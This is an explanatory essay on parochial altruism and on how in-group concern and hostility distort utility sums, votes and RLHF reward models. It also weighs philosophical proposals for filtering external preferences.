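Ross and Pisor studied two Colombian communities, one coastal and one inland, where Afrocolombians live alongside indigenous Emberá. They asked residents who their friends were and who they had recently shared food or money with. Then 230 residents played three games with photographs of every adult in their community. In the first, they could keep coins or give them to anyone pictured. In the second, each photograph had a coin on it, which they could take or leave. In the third, they could pay to reduce someone's payout.

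In the giving game, both ethnic groups favoured their own members in both communities. In the third game, coastal participants spent on average only 16 per cent of their money on harming anyone, and inland participants only 9 per cent. At least half of the participants spent nothing, and the rest showed no clear ethnic pattern in whom they chose to harm.

The communities differed most in the taking game. Inland, both Afrocolombians and Emberá took more from the other group than from their own. On the coast, Afrocolombians left coins for Emberá at least as often as for other Afrocolombians. Coastal Afrocolombians also showed no reliable ethnic preference when they shared food and money in daily life, whereas inland Afrocolombians favoured their own group.

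Interviews suggested a reason. People in both communities thought it right to take from those who could afford it and leave coins for those in need. On the coast, everyone agreed that the Emberá were poorer. Inland, many Afrocolombians believed their Emberá neighbours were as well off as the Emberá on a nearby indigenous reserve. They were mistaken, since the average Afrocolombian household had about 3.7 times the wealth of the average Emberá household in both communities. Inland Emberá often said they took coins from people who had refused to help them.

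Ross and Pisor conclude that perceived economic need, "not group identity per se", drives parochial altruism where it occurs. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the two communities also differ in the relative size and bargaining power of their groups, and the researchers did not measure what each resident believed about each neighbour's wealth. Differences in actual wealth, food security and kinship did not account for most of the favouritism. Perceived need therefore explains why the communities differed in the taking game better than it explains why people in both gave more to their own group.

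### Could altruism and hostility have evolved together?

*The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* addresses the puzzle of how altruism and hostility to outsiders evolved. Both traits leave a person worse off, so natural selection should work against them.

Choi and Bowles used game theory and computer simulations to show how hostility to outsiders and willingness to make sacrifices for insiders could have supported each other in conditions that were likely around the end of the last ice age. Hostility makes conflict between groups more common. Groups with many members who have both traits are more likely to win these conflicts, and the winners spread. In the simulations, neither trait could survive without the other.

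A trait can become rarer within every group and still become more common overall. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, with 80 parochial altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Suppose also that parochial altruists have nine children for every ten that others have. After one generation, their share falls from 80 to 78 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 18 per cent in the second. Without conflict, their share of the whole population falls from 50 to 47 per cent. But if the first group wins a war and expands to three quarters of the population, their overall share rises to 63 per cent.

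The model shows that the two traits could have evolved together. It does not show that they did, or that they usually occur together in people today. Pisor and Ross, in *Parochial altruism* (2023), object that some researchers treat the combination as a synonym for relations between human groups, although it varies greatly between individuals, situations and groups.

Several field results support this objection. Hruschka and Henrich cite a comparison of 186 small-scale societies in which hostility toward other ethnic groups was not correlated with how strongly people belonged to their own. The Colombians favoured their own group when giving but not when paying to harm others. In Papua New Guinea, people shared with outsiders and punished on their behalf, though less often than they did for their own group. This is hard to explain if altruism spread because cooperative groups eliminated the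 others.

Loyalty to one's own group and hostility to outsiders may appear together mainly when groups are in conflict, in which case studies of peaceful villages would miss the combination. If so, loyalty would not predict hostility in ordinary conditions, and an AI system that inferred one from the other would often be wrong.

### Why some communities are more parochial than others

Hruschka and Henrich favour an explanation based on institutions and material insecurity. Where public services and safety nets work well, people depend less on relatives and friends in a crisis and can deal with strangers more safely. Countries with more effective governments tend to have less favouritism.

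A rival theory is that people in places with more infectious disease keep away from outsiders to avoid infection. Hruschka and Henrich tested the two theories against each other and found consistent support only for material insecurity. They used the death rates of early European settlers to separate cause from correlation. Where these rates were low, more colonisers stayed and built institutions whose effects have lasted, so the rates can stand in for the quality of government today. But this method is poorly suited to ruling out disease, because disease killed many of the settlers and may still be common in the same places.

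War seems to change how people treat insiders more than how they treat outsiders. Hruschka and Henrich describe research in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which people who had experienced war were more egalitarian toward their own group, but no different toward others. The effect was strongest among those who were about 7 to 20 years old at the time. In Burundi, both war and drought made people more altruistic toward neighbours. If α rises while γ stays the same, insiders' effective weights go up, which leaves outsiders relatively worse off.

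Evidence on whether markets encourage generosity is mixed. In experiments across 24 societies, people in communities with more market trade divided money more evenly with anonymous partners, perhaps because regular trade teaches people to deal fairly with strangers. In Bolivia, the people who seemed to have the least access to markets invested the most in outsiders. The findings are compatible, since a society's norms of fairness and an individual's need for outside partners may both encourage generosity. The studies may also have measured different kinds of generosity, because an anonymous partner is not necessarily an outsider.

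Favouritism toward relatives can look like favouritism toward an ethnic group, but in Colombia the ethnic bias largely remained after Ross and Pisor accounted for kinship. Family ties may also shape attitudes toward non-relatives. Hruschka and Henrich report that in countries where people favour family more, they also tend to favour friends and compatriots more. Some researchers think Protestantism reduced favouritism by weakening the extended family. People in countries with Protestant majorities do report less favouritism, even after adjustment for economic security and government effectiveness.

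### What a measured weight depends on

The Colombian results suggest that beliefs about need could badly distort a measured concern weight. Suppose someone cares equally about an insider and an outsider and has 100 coins to divide between them. Suppose also that the value of money grows with the logarithm of the amount. If they believe the insider has 100 coins and the outsider 150, they will give 75 to the insider and 25 to the outsider, so that both end up with 175. A researcher who did not know about these beliefs would conclude that the outsider's weight was a third of the insider's. If the person then learned that the outsider had only 50 coins, they would give 25 to the insider and 75 to the outsider, and the outsider's weight would appear to be three times the insider's, although the true weights were equal throughout. Cappelen and colleagues avoided this problem by telling respondents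 that both recipients had the same standard of living. People who rank policies or chatbot answers usually get no such information.

Real changes in concern can matter just as much. In the two-policy example, a member of group A with an α of 0.8 prefers policy Y if their γ is above 0.6 and policy X if it is below. Suppose a developer surveyed the members of A during a dispute with their neighbours, when their γ was 0.5, and it rose to 0.7 after the dispute ended. A system that still used the old figure would count them as supporters of X when they now preferred Y.

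Repeating the survey would fix this, but each new dispute would then change the result while it lasted. The developer could instead estimate what people would want if they knew the facts, but would have to decide what the facts were. Waiting for better conditions to remove the bias could take a long time. Hruschka and Henrich cite evidence that attitudes to family persist among second-generation immigrants, who move less and live with their parents longer if their families came from countries with strong family ties. A developer who treats one measurement as people's settled values therefore needs a reason for choosing the conditions under which it was taken.

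## What happens if such preferences are simply added up?

If a developer knew exactly how much weight everyone gives to everyone else, the simplest procedure would be to add up people's utilities, including their concern for others, and choose the option with the highest total. In *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014) worked out what such a total contains when people in a social network make a joint decision, such as friends choosing a film.

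### Effective weights

Let xₖ be person k's own welfare under some option, and let wⱼₖ be the weight that person j gives it. Each person also gives some weight to their own welfare. Person j's utility is then

uⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ

Add up the utilities of all n people and collect every term that contains xₖ. Person k's welfare appears once for each person who cares about it, so its multiplier in the total is

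ωₖ = w₁ₖ + w₂ₖ + … + wₙₖ

This is person k's effective weight, and the total is just ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ωₙxₙ.

In the two-policy example, suppose everyone gives their own welfare a weight of 1, each fellow member's welfare 0.2, and outsiders' welfare 0. A member of A has 59 fellow members, so that member's welfare has an effective weight of 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8 in the sum.

| Group | Members | Effective weight of each | Contribution to X | Contribution to Y |
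|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12.8 | 3,840 | 3,072 |
| B | 30 | 6.8 | 204 | 816 |
| C | 10 | 2.8 | 28 | 112 |
| Total | 100 | | 4,072 | 4,000 |

Policy X now wins, although Y produces more welfare. People in all three groups care equally strongly about each fellow member. A's members count for more only because their group is larger, so each of them has more people who care about them. The result switches from Y to X once the weight for each fellow member exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09.

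This advantage depends on concern growing with the number of people in the group. In the formula by Böhm and colleagues, α multiplies the payoff of a typical insider, not the sum of all insiders' payoffs. If each person gives a weight of 0.8 to the average welfare of their fellow members, everyone receives a total weight of 0.8 from their group, whatever its size. Everyone's effective weight is then 1.8, and Y wins by 720 to 612.

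A survey described in Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004) suggests that people's concern for a group grows much more slowly than the group's size. Residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about 5 times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and only about 6 times as much to reduce it for everyone in the United States, which has more than 20 times the state's population. The payments were hypothetical, but they suggest that the first calculation overstates the advantage of very large groups.

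### A fixed budget of concern

Salehi-Abari and Boutilier assume that each person's weights add up to 1, so anyone who gives more weight to others has less left for themselves. If each member of A divides this weight equally among all 60 members, including themselves, each member receives a total of 60 × 1/60 = 1. The same happens in B and C, because each group's total weight equals its number of members and all of it stays within the group. Everyone therefore has an effective weight of 1, and Y wins by 400 to 340, as it would if everyone were selfish.

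A budget does not protect people who are generous to outsiders. Suppose B's members keep half of their concern for their own group and spread the other half evenly over all 100 people. Each B member then receives 0.5 from the first half and 0.15 from the second, for a total of 0.65. Everyone else receives 1 from their own group and 0.15 from B, for a total of 1.15. Y still wins, but only by 400 to 376.

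If B's members spread all their concern equally over everyone, their effective weight falls to 0.3, the others' rises to 1.3, and X wins by 412 to 400. Each B member still prefers Y, because average welfare is 4 under Y and 3.4 under X. But each B member's stated utility is now only 0.6 higher under Y, down from 3, which is too little to outweigh A's preference for X. Simple addition therefore penalises B's members for being fair when A's are not, and C's members suffer too.

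The result also depends on what people care about. In a second version of the model, people care about each other's overall satisfaction, which includes concern for third parties. If Ann cares about Ben and Ben cares about Cara, Cara's satisfaction also affects Ann's. *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson, 2019) gives an example in which four people choose among three options. One option wins if only people's own tastes count, another wins if people also care about each other's tastes, and the third wins if they care about each other's overall satisfaction.

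In this second version, B's half-generosity makes X win by 437 to 400. Some of the concern that B's members give each other passes on to outsiders, while A and C pass none back. As a result, the effective weight of a B member falls from 0.65 to about 0.06, and everyone else's rises to 1.40. The fall is this steep because people give themselves no more weight than any other member of their group. If they gave themselves more, less concern would pass to outsiders.

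### Hostility

Both versions exclude negative weights, so they cannot describe spiteful or envious people, as Salehi-Abari and colleagues acknowledge. In the first version, however, the effective weight is a sum, so it can be calculated the same way when some weights are negative.

Suppose everyone gives their own welfare a weight of 1, each of A's 60 members also gives each B member's welfare a weight of h, and all other weights are zero. Each B member's welfare then has a total weight of 1 + 60h, which is negative when h is below −1/60. In that case, making a B member worse off raises the total even if nobody else gains. If h is −1/30, taking one unit of welfare from a B member raises the total as much as giving one unit to a C member.

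B's members lose out well before their weight turns negative. X's total exceeds Y's once h falls below −1/90, at which point each B member still has an effective weight of one third.

These thresholds are tiny because each B member is the target of 60 people. If A's members instead direct their hostility at B's average welfare, each B member receives only a thirtieth of it from each A member. A B member's effective weight is then negative only if the weight on B's average is below −1/2. For the ten members of C, the threshold is −1/6. This fits Chang's defence of Bernard Williams's example, where the result depends on the ratio of the majority to the minority.

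Solidarity within the targeted group can offset hostility. If members of each group give each other a weight of 0.2, as in the first example, a B member's weight turns negative only when h falls below −0.11, but the weight of a member of the smaller group C turns negative once h falls below −0.05. Goodwill among the majority can also offset hostility. Fifty A members who give each B member a weight of 0.01 cancel out ten who give −0.05. The Democrats studied by Columbus and colleagues gave Republicans a positive weight on average, even though some chose to harm them.

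### Does adding up concern count people twice?

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that it is a mistake to add up utilities that include concern for others. In his example, one person cares only about their own welfare, while the other also gives the first person's welfare a weight of 0.5.

| | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
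|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Second option | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

The first option produces more welfare but less utility than the second, because utility counts the first person's welfare 1.5 times. Ng argues that a sum of welfare already fully counts the first person, so the second person's concern adds nothing. He compares this to laws against neglecting children, which should make parents weigh their children's welfare as much as their own, but no more.

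Ng wants to count some effects of caring about others. If a mother grieves for her child, her own welfare is lower, and counting her grief does not count the child's welfare twice. He calls this "minding". "Concerning" changes what someone prefers without changing how well their own life goes.

To show that people can care about others apart from any effect on their own happiness, Ng imagines that the Devil gives you two seconds to choose between two buttons. The first sends you to a life of bliss and everyone else to hell. The second makes you very slightly less happy than the first would, but gives everyone else a good life. You will forget the choice immediately, so guilt cannot affect your happiness. Ng believes most people would press the second button, even though it leaves them slightly worse off.

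Ng would therefore count minding and leave out concerning, whereas Harsanyi would leave out all external preferences. Ng's rule helps outsiders only in some cases. If A's members want each other to do well but are no happier when they do, leaving out their concern gives everyone an effective weight of 1. If they are happier, that extra happiness counts and could still tip the total toward X. The same is true of a hostile majority's distress, although Ng accepts that there may be practical reasons to disregard some such preferences.

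Bergstrom reaches a similar conclusion about public spending, using an example in which Alice and Bob are considering a larger flat. It would cost an extra $250 a month and give Alice a study and Bob a lounge. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits seem to come to $300, more than the extra rent. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, and neither is glad that the other is doing the same.

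The mistake is to include their concern in the benefits but not in the costs. If each gives the other's gains and losses a weight of 0.5, each person's gains and losses count 1.5 times in the total. The benefits are then $300 and the costs $375, so the decision is the same as with the private figures of $200 and $250. Concern can change the decision only if some people receive more of it than others, as A's members do in the two-policy example.

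Bergstrom shows that if the private benefits of a project exceed its cost, there is a way to pay for it that makes everyone better off, as long as people who care about others respect what those others want for themselves. But a test based on private benefits can reject projects that everyone would support, because people may willingly accept a loss to help someone they care about.

He also cites an objection by another economist, Hanemann, that altruistic reasons for valuing something are as legitimate as any other. This is a good objection if the total is meant to reflect what people want, but a much weaker one if it is meant to measure how well their lives go, because then nothing justifies counting a member of A 12.8 times and a member of C 2.8 times.

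### From votes to rewards

AI developers usually see only which of two answers a rater prefers, not how much the rater cares. If people in the two-policy example vote for whichever policy is better for them, X wins by 60 votes to 40, even though each of the 40 loses more than each of the 60 gains.

Reward models have the same problem. Halpern and colleagues explain that if the developer has unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others, the model ranks answers by their Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

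This is because the best-fitting scores have to predict each answer's average win rate correctly. If the model predicted a 50 per cent win rate for an answer that actually won 60 per cent of its comparisons, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

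With only two answers, X has a Borda score of 60 per cent and Y has 40 per cent. The gap between their rewards is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. In the ideal case, the probability that the trained model gives each answer is proportional to

starting probability × exp(strength × reward)

The strength is higher when the penalty for departing from the starting model is lower. If the starting model gives X and Y equal probability, the results are as follows:

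| Training strength | Probability of X | Average total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 370 |
| 1 | 60% | 364 |
| 5 | 88% | 347 |
| 10 | 98% | 341 |

At a training strength of 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to its support. Stronger training gives a modest majority near-total control, and average welfare falls. Many developers also replace the raters' individual answers to each comparison with the majority's choice, so a 60 per cent majority counts the same as a unanimous vote.

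However, a majority does not always win under Borda. Suppose the comparisons also include a slightly worse copy of Y, which everyone ranks just below Y. Y now beats its copy every time and X 40 per cent of the time, so its average score is 70 per cent. X beats each of them 60 per cent of the time, so its score is only 60 per cent and Y wins. A worse copy of X would help X in the same way. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the choice of which answers to compare can matter as much as the raters' preferences.

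Real reward models also depart from the ideal because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which this makes a model give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers.

### How far can a vote miss the best total?

Distortion measures how much welfare a voting rule can lose because it has no information about how strongly people feel. It is the total welfare from the best option divided by the total welfare from the winner, in the worst case consistent with the votes. In the two-policy example, the ratio for X is only 400/340, or about 1.18, but it can be far higher.

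Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, give the example of 100 voters split evenly between two options. Each supporter of the first option gets a benefit of 1 if it wins, and each supporter of the second gets 100 if that one wins. Neither group benefits from the other's option. If the first option wins the tie, the total benefit is 50 instead of 5,000. Raising the benefit of 100 can make the ratio between these totals as large as you like, so no non-random rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a limit on it.

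The problem can be smaller when raters are inconsistent, because people tend to choose more consistently when more is at stake. Suppose people choose the better policy for themselves 73 per cent of the time when the difference in welfare is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when it is 3. X then wins only about 46 per cent of comparisons, and Y has the higher Borda score. If people were five times as sensitive to the difference, X would win almost 60 per cent.

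Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse this effect. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number, β, for how closely people's choices follow their utility. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This limit is 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves it. This method looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion could grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point.

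In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the starting model tends to give. They show that without this mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Disagreement among raters is therefore not enough by itself to make RLHF fail badly.

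Such guarantees concern average utility across the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantees do not extend to each group. They propose giving different groups different answers, one of several alternative rules discussed later. Utility here also means whatever determines people's choices, so it includes any weight raters give to fellow members. If that weight is 0.2 for each member, even a method with no distortion would choose X, by 4,072 to 4,000.

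### Concern for everyone and concern for one's own

Flanigan and colleagues show that distortion has a limit if voters care about everyone. They assume that each voter judges an option by

(1 − p) × own welfare + p × average welfare

where p is the voter's public spirit. Someone with a p of 0 is selfish, and someone with a p of 1 cares only about the average.

Suppose the winner produces much less average welfare than the best option. Anyone with public spirit who still ranks the winner higher must be getting a lot from it personally, or the difference in the averages would have changed their mind. Their gains are part of the winner's total, so the more such voters there are, the higher that total must be. If s is the share of voters who rank the winner above the best option, this reasoning gives

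best total / winner's total ≤ 1 + (1 − p) / (p × s)

In a majority vote between two options, s is at least one half. With more options, the limit depends on the voting rule. The Copeland rule chooses the option that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes.

| Public spirit of every voter (p) | Majority vote, two options | Copeland, any number of options | Borda, 10 options | Borda, 100 options |
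|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 361 | 91 | 901 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 49 | 31 | 301 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 101 |

The limit on Borda's distortion grows with the number of options, which seems bad for reward models because a chatbot could give endlessly many answers. But Flanigan and colleagues assume that people always rank options according to these values. Gölz and colleagues found that Borda's distortion does not have to grow with the number of options when people choose less consistently. Replacing the raters' answers with the majority's choice hides how large the majority was, but it makes the reward model behave like Copeland, which has the better guarantee when every voter has some public spirit and there are many options.

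*The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting* (Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to votes on how to spend a shared budget. If voters rank individual projects, the best possible guarantee gets worse in proportion to the number of projects. Ranking whole packages of projects allows much better guarantees, but the strongest require ranking a very large number of packages.

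Public spirit prevents large losses more reliably than small ones. In the two-policy example, a member of A values X at 5 − 1.6p and Y at 4, so they switch to Y only if p is above 0.625. Someone who gives their own welfare and the average equal weight (p = 0.5) still votes for X. But if Y gave each member of B and C 10 units instead of 4, the same person would switch, because they would value Y at 5.2 and X at 4.2.

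Copeland's guarantee holds even if up to half of the voters have no public spirit, though the limit gets worse by a constant factor. But A's members are 60 per cent of the population. If none of them cared about outsiders, they would vote for X even if they gained almost nothing from it and everyone else lost a great deal. Flanigan and colleagues also prove that under any reasonable voting rule, an increase in public spirit can lead to a worse outcome in some elections.

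Flanigan and colleagues distinguish public spirit from altruism toward a subgroup. The difference matters here because a member of A who cares about A's average welfare, instead of everyone's, will never switch to Y. However much weight they give A's average, X is worth 5 to them and Y is worth 4.

Altruism within a group can even make the result worse. Suppose X gives 40 members of A 6 units each and the other 20 only 3, while everything else stays the same. The total for X is still 340. If everyone votes selfishly, the 20 who lose out vote with B and C for Y, which wins by 60 votes to 40. But if those 20 give more than half of their weight to A's average welfare, they vote for X against their own interests. X then wins by 60 to 40, although it gives society as a whole 60 fewer units of welfare than Y.

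## Should preferences about outsiders be removed before counting?

If group A's concern for its own members tips the total from policy Y to policy X, a developer could leave that concern out and add up the rest. This is preference filtering, which philosophers also call laundering preferences. Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995) describes such a rule as an input filter, because it excludes certain preferences from the count. An output filter counts every preference and then blocks certain results, as constitutional rights do. Goodin thinks output filters come too late, because a government that weighs some people's wish to degrade others has already shown those others disrespect, even if it doesn't act on that wish.

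Some proposals would remove only malice, while others would remove everything people want for or against anyone else.

### Leaving out malice

In his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi filtered preferences in two steps. He first replaced what people appear to want with what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This removes hostility that rests on a mistake, such as a false belief that outsiders are planning an attack. Some people would still be hostile, so he also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that the duty to satisfy other people's preferences comes from goodwill toward them, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Malicious people remain members of the moral community, and their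 other preferences still count.

An example by the economist Amartya Sen, which Chang retells, shows why a filter seems necessary. Sen imagines two societies, one where the government has taxed a richer person to help a poorer one, and another where it has let one person torture another for pleasure. One person gains and the other loses by the same amounts in both societies, so a rule that counts only amounts of utility has to treat them as equally good.

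Harsanyi's reason depends on his view of where morality comes from. Some utilitarians start from the rules that self-interested people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. These people would have a reason to count a sadist's pleasure, since any of them might turn out to be the sadist. Chang answers that nobody has to start there, and that an observer committed to equal concern for everyone is at least as good a starting point. The exclusion follows from the observer's equal concern, but not from the self-interested choice.

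In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes three principles for AI. The first, which he repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that a machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Taken literally, this includes malicious preferences. Following Harsanyi, Russell cautiously suggests that designers could discount preferences for other people's suffering. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he gives the extreme case of a religious belief that requires killing you. He says your right to life always overrides that belief, which limits how much weight such beliefs can have.

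Envy is harder to remove. Suppose someone loses 0.3 units of utility for each unit by which a neighbour is better off. If x is this person's welfare and y is the neighbour's, their utility is x − 0.3(y − x), or 1.3x − 0.3y. The neighbour's welfare has a negative weight, just as it would for a malicious person. If a filter deletes only the negative term, it leaves 1.3x, so envious people count for more than everyone else.

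The same formula could describe a member of C who thinks it is unfair that A's members get 5 each under policy X while C's members get 1. A filter that deletes resentment would delete this complaint too, unless it could distinguish envy from a justified grievance.

Filtering out malicious preferences also leaves favouritism in place. Suppose, as before, that everyone gives their own welfare a weight of 1 and each fellow member's welfare a weight of 0.2, but that A's members also give the welfare of each member of B a weight of −0.05.

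| What the system counts | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,982 | 3,640 |
| Everything except hostility | 4,072 | 4,000 |
| Each person's own welfare only | 340 | 400 |

Removing the hostility narrows the gap, but the favouritism alone still makes X win. Only the last filter returns Y.

A filter that keeps love for insiders and drops hate for outsiders also has to tell the two apart. It can't do this when people divide a fixed sum between an insider and an outsider, because giving more to one means giving less to the other. A person who loves insiders and a person who hates outsiders may always choose the same division, yet the filter would treat them differently.

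### Leaving out every preference about other people

Dworkin wanted to exclude all external preferences, kind and unkind. In his example, a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays and 15 are admirers, the pool wins 55 to 45 with the admirers' votes and loses 45 to 40 without them. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. How much a person's wishes count then depends on how much others like or respect that person.

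The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving out the admirers undercounts them, which denies them the equal respect that Dworkin wanted to protect. Each admirer has cast one vote, like everybody else. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove, since counting the admirers looks like counting the swimmers twice only to someone who already thinks the admirers' preferences should not count. Dworkin later wrote that he had meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

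Hart and Dworkin measured equality differently. Hart is right if equality means an equal say, because nobody in the town has two votes. But the swimmers' welfare has a higher effective weight than the theatregoers', so Dworkin is right if equality means giving each person's welfare equal weight. Dworkin's measure is the relevant one for a system that is supposed to promote welfare.

Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less because they are Jews. Dworkin argued that utilitarianism cannot be neutral about this preference, because it denies the utilitarian claim that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) casts doubt on whether counting the preference would contradict utilitarianism. If the Nazi's preference prevailed, it would do so on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's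 own claim about why it should prevail.

Chang finds no strict contradiction either, but thinks that counting such preferences puts a utilitarian in the awkward position of sacrificing some people's interests to a theory the utilitarian believes is false, merely because it is popular. He also thinks Dworkin's argument excludes the wrong preferences. It excludes those based on John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, because that theory also rivals utilitarianism, but not those of someone who has no theory and simply feels more warmly toward their own group.

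Chang therefore proposes a different reason for removing preferences about outsiders. An observer who gives equal weight to everyone's equal interests would ignore any interest that rests on unequal concern for other people. This reasoning applies to ordinary favouritism as well as hatred, and it doesn't depend on any claim about rival theories. Harsanyi moved in the same direction, and by 1988 he no longer counted even people's greater concern for family and friends.

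Chang adds that giving these preferences less weight would not be enough, because a large enough majority would still determine the result, as in Williams's example.

### The case for counting everything

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell are welfarists, meaning that they judge policies only by how well off people are, regardless of where their satisfaction comes from. They would count a taste for fairness like any other taste. They expect a sadist's gain to be smaller than the victims' losses, and they suggest that policies that frustrate hostile preferences may eventually change those preferences. Chang replies that the wrongness of genocide should not depend on how large the majority is or whether it can change its mind.

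Their more general argument uses the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should rank the preferred option higher. They argue that any standard that depends on anything other than people's utilities must sometimes violate this principle by favoring an option that is worse for everyone.

Suppose each of the 100 people in the two-policy society would give up one unit of welfare to send medicine abroad, to people who have no standing in the system. If the system counts only personal welfare, it calculates a loss of 100 units and no gain, so it rejects a plan that all 100 people support.

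Chang puts the Pareto principle first and applies fairness only when people disagree. Under his rule, the medicine is sent. He admits that his formulas for social welfare violate some technical conditions that social choice theorists sometimes impose, but he considers those conditions too restrictive.

This answers Kaplow and Shavell's logical point, because a theory of fairness can give unanimity priority without abandoning the rest of its content. It helps the people abroad much less, because if one of the 100 objects, the filter applies again and the system rejects the plan despite 99 supporters. Removing external preferences takes away the goodwill that people without standing depend on. It is therefore much safer in a system that gives standing to everyone it affects, because their welfare then counts directly.

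### Would people accept such a filter?

Goodin looked for reasons that people with objectionable preferences could accept for excluding those preferences. Their choices may misrepresent what they want. They may wish they did not have a preference, as addicts often do, or it may conflict with their other preferences. In Goodin's example, a sadist enjoys humiliating a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's dignity. The sadist's enjoyment therefore depends on the respect that he wants public policy to deny.

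These reasons will not persuade someone who has thought about it and simply wants their own group to have more. Goodin also argues from a bargain in which everyone gives up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does too. But a permanent majority has little to gain from this. A's 60 members would give up an advantage over C's ten members in return for protection they do not need. Goodin accepts that majorities tolerate rules protecting such minorities only out of moral principle.

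He also argues that people filter their own preferences when they decide things together. Anthropologists found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because community-oriented values mattered more to them during the meetings. American voters' choices have followed the state of the national economy more closely than their own finances. This self-filtering removes selfish preferences and keeps public-spirited ones, whereas Dworkin's filter does the reverse. It also may not help outsiders, since villagers can become more community-minded without considering the next village. In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, asking people what was morally right barely reduced favouritism.

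*Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel 1998) offers a reason that should appeal to fair-minded people. Iago wants a whole cake, and Desdemona thinks they should each have half. If a planner treats these as two competing demands and splits the difference, Iago gets three quarters. If Desdemona accepts that compromise as fair and the planner splits the difference again, Iago gets seven eighths. Another round gives him fifteen sixteenths, and eventually she has almost nothing. She loses her share because the planner counts her view of what is fair as if it were a self-interested demand.

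But Sobel does not want to count only well-being. Someone may care more about saving a rainforest than about their career, and may not feel properly represented by a system that promotes only their career. His alternative, the autonomy principle, lets people choose which of their concerns to include once they understand how the system will combine them. Desdemona could then ask for the whole cake, knowing that the procedure will ensure fairness.

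This would help B's members in the earlier example with a fixed budget of concern, where their fairness counted against them. Once they understood the procedure, they could put their weight on their own welfare instead, and Y would win. Without such a budget, the principle would let A's members bring back the favouritism that a filter removes. Sobel also acknowledges that people could misstate what they want to get a better result.

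### Favouring one's own

Treating partiality as a defect faces a serious objection. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarianism neglects people's attachments and treats people as mere locations of utility, like petrol tanks in an analysis of national petrol consumption. A mother may want most of all for her children to do well, and a system that counts only her own comfort leaves out much of what she cares about.

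Many people also think that they have special obligations to their children, friends or community. A father who divided his time equally among all the children in town would be failing his own. A practical argument also supports these obligations, since children usually do better when particular adults are responsible for them than when everyone is equally responsible for every child. But this division of labour works only if everyone has someone responsible for them, and it doesn't justify neglecting people who have no one.

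Confucian ethics offers one of the oldest defences of partiality. The philosopher Mozi taught that people should care for other families and states as they do for their own. Mencius, a follower of Confucius, objected that this amounted to denying one's father. He thought concern should be strongest toward parents and weaken with distance, but that people should also extend the respect they show their own family's elders to the elders of other families. In terms of concern weights, this supports an α above γ and a γ above zero, so it does not support indifference or hostility to outsiders.

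None of this shows that a system shared with outsiders should favour anyone's family. A father may spend every evening helping his daughter prepare for an exam, but he may not raise her mark if he is the examiner. Goodin similarly thinks that utilitarian calculation is a good guide for public officials but a poor guide to personal conduct, where affection and character matter more. Chang holds that liberal principles protect people who act on their moral and altruistic feelings in their own lives, but not people who impose those feelings on others.

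A filter can respect this distinction. The shared system counts each person's welfare once, and people can then spend what they receive on their families, temples or villages. In the earlier calculation, letting everyone put their partiality into the shared total gave A's members far more weight than C's, even though the same rule applied to everyone.

The distinction is less clear when people disagree about who shares the system. A town council has a special duty to its residents, so an AI system that works only for the council could reasonably put those residents first, within limits. There is no such reason for a chatbot used by A, B and C to put A first.

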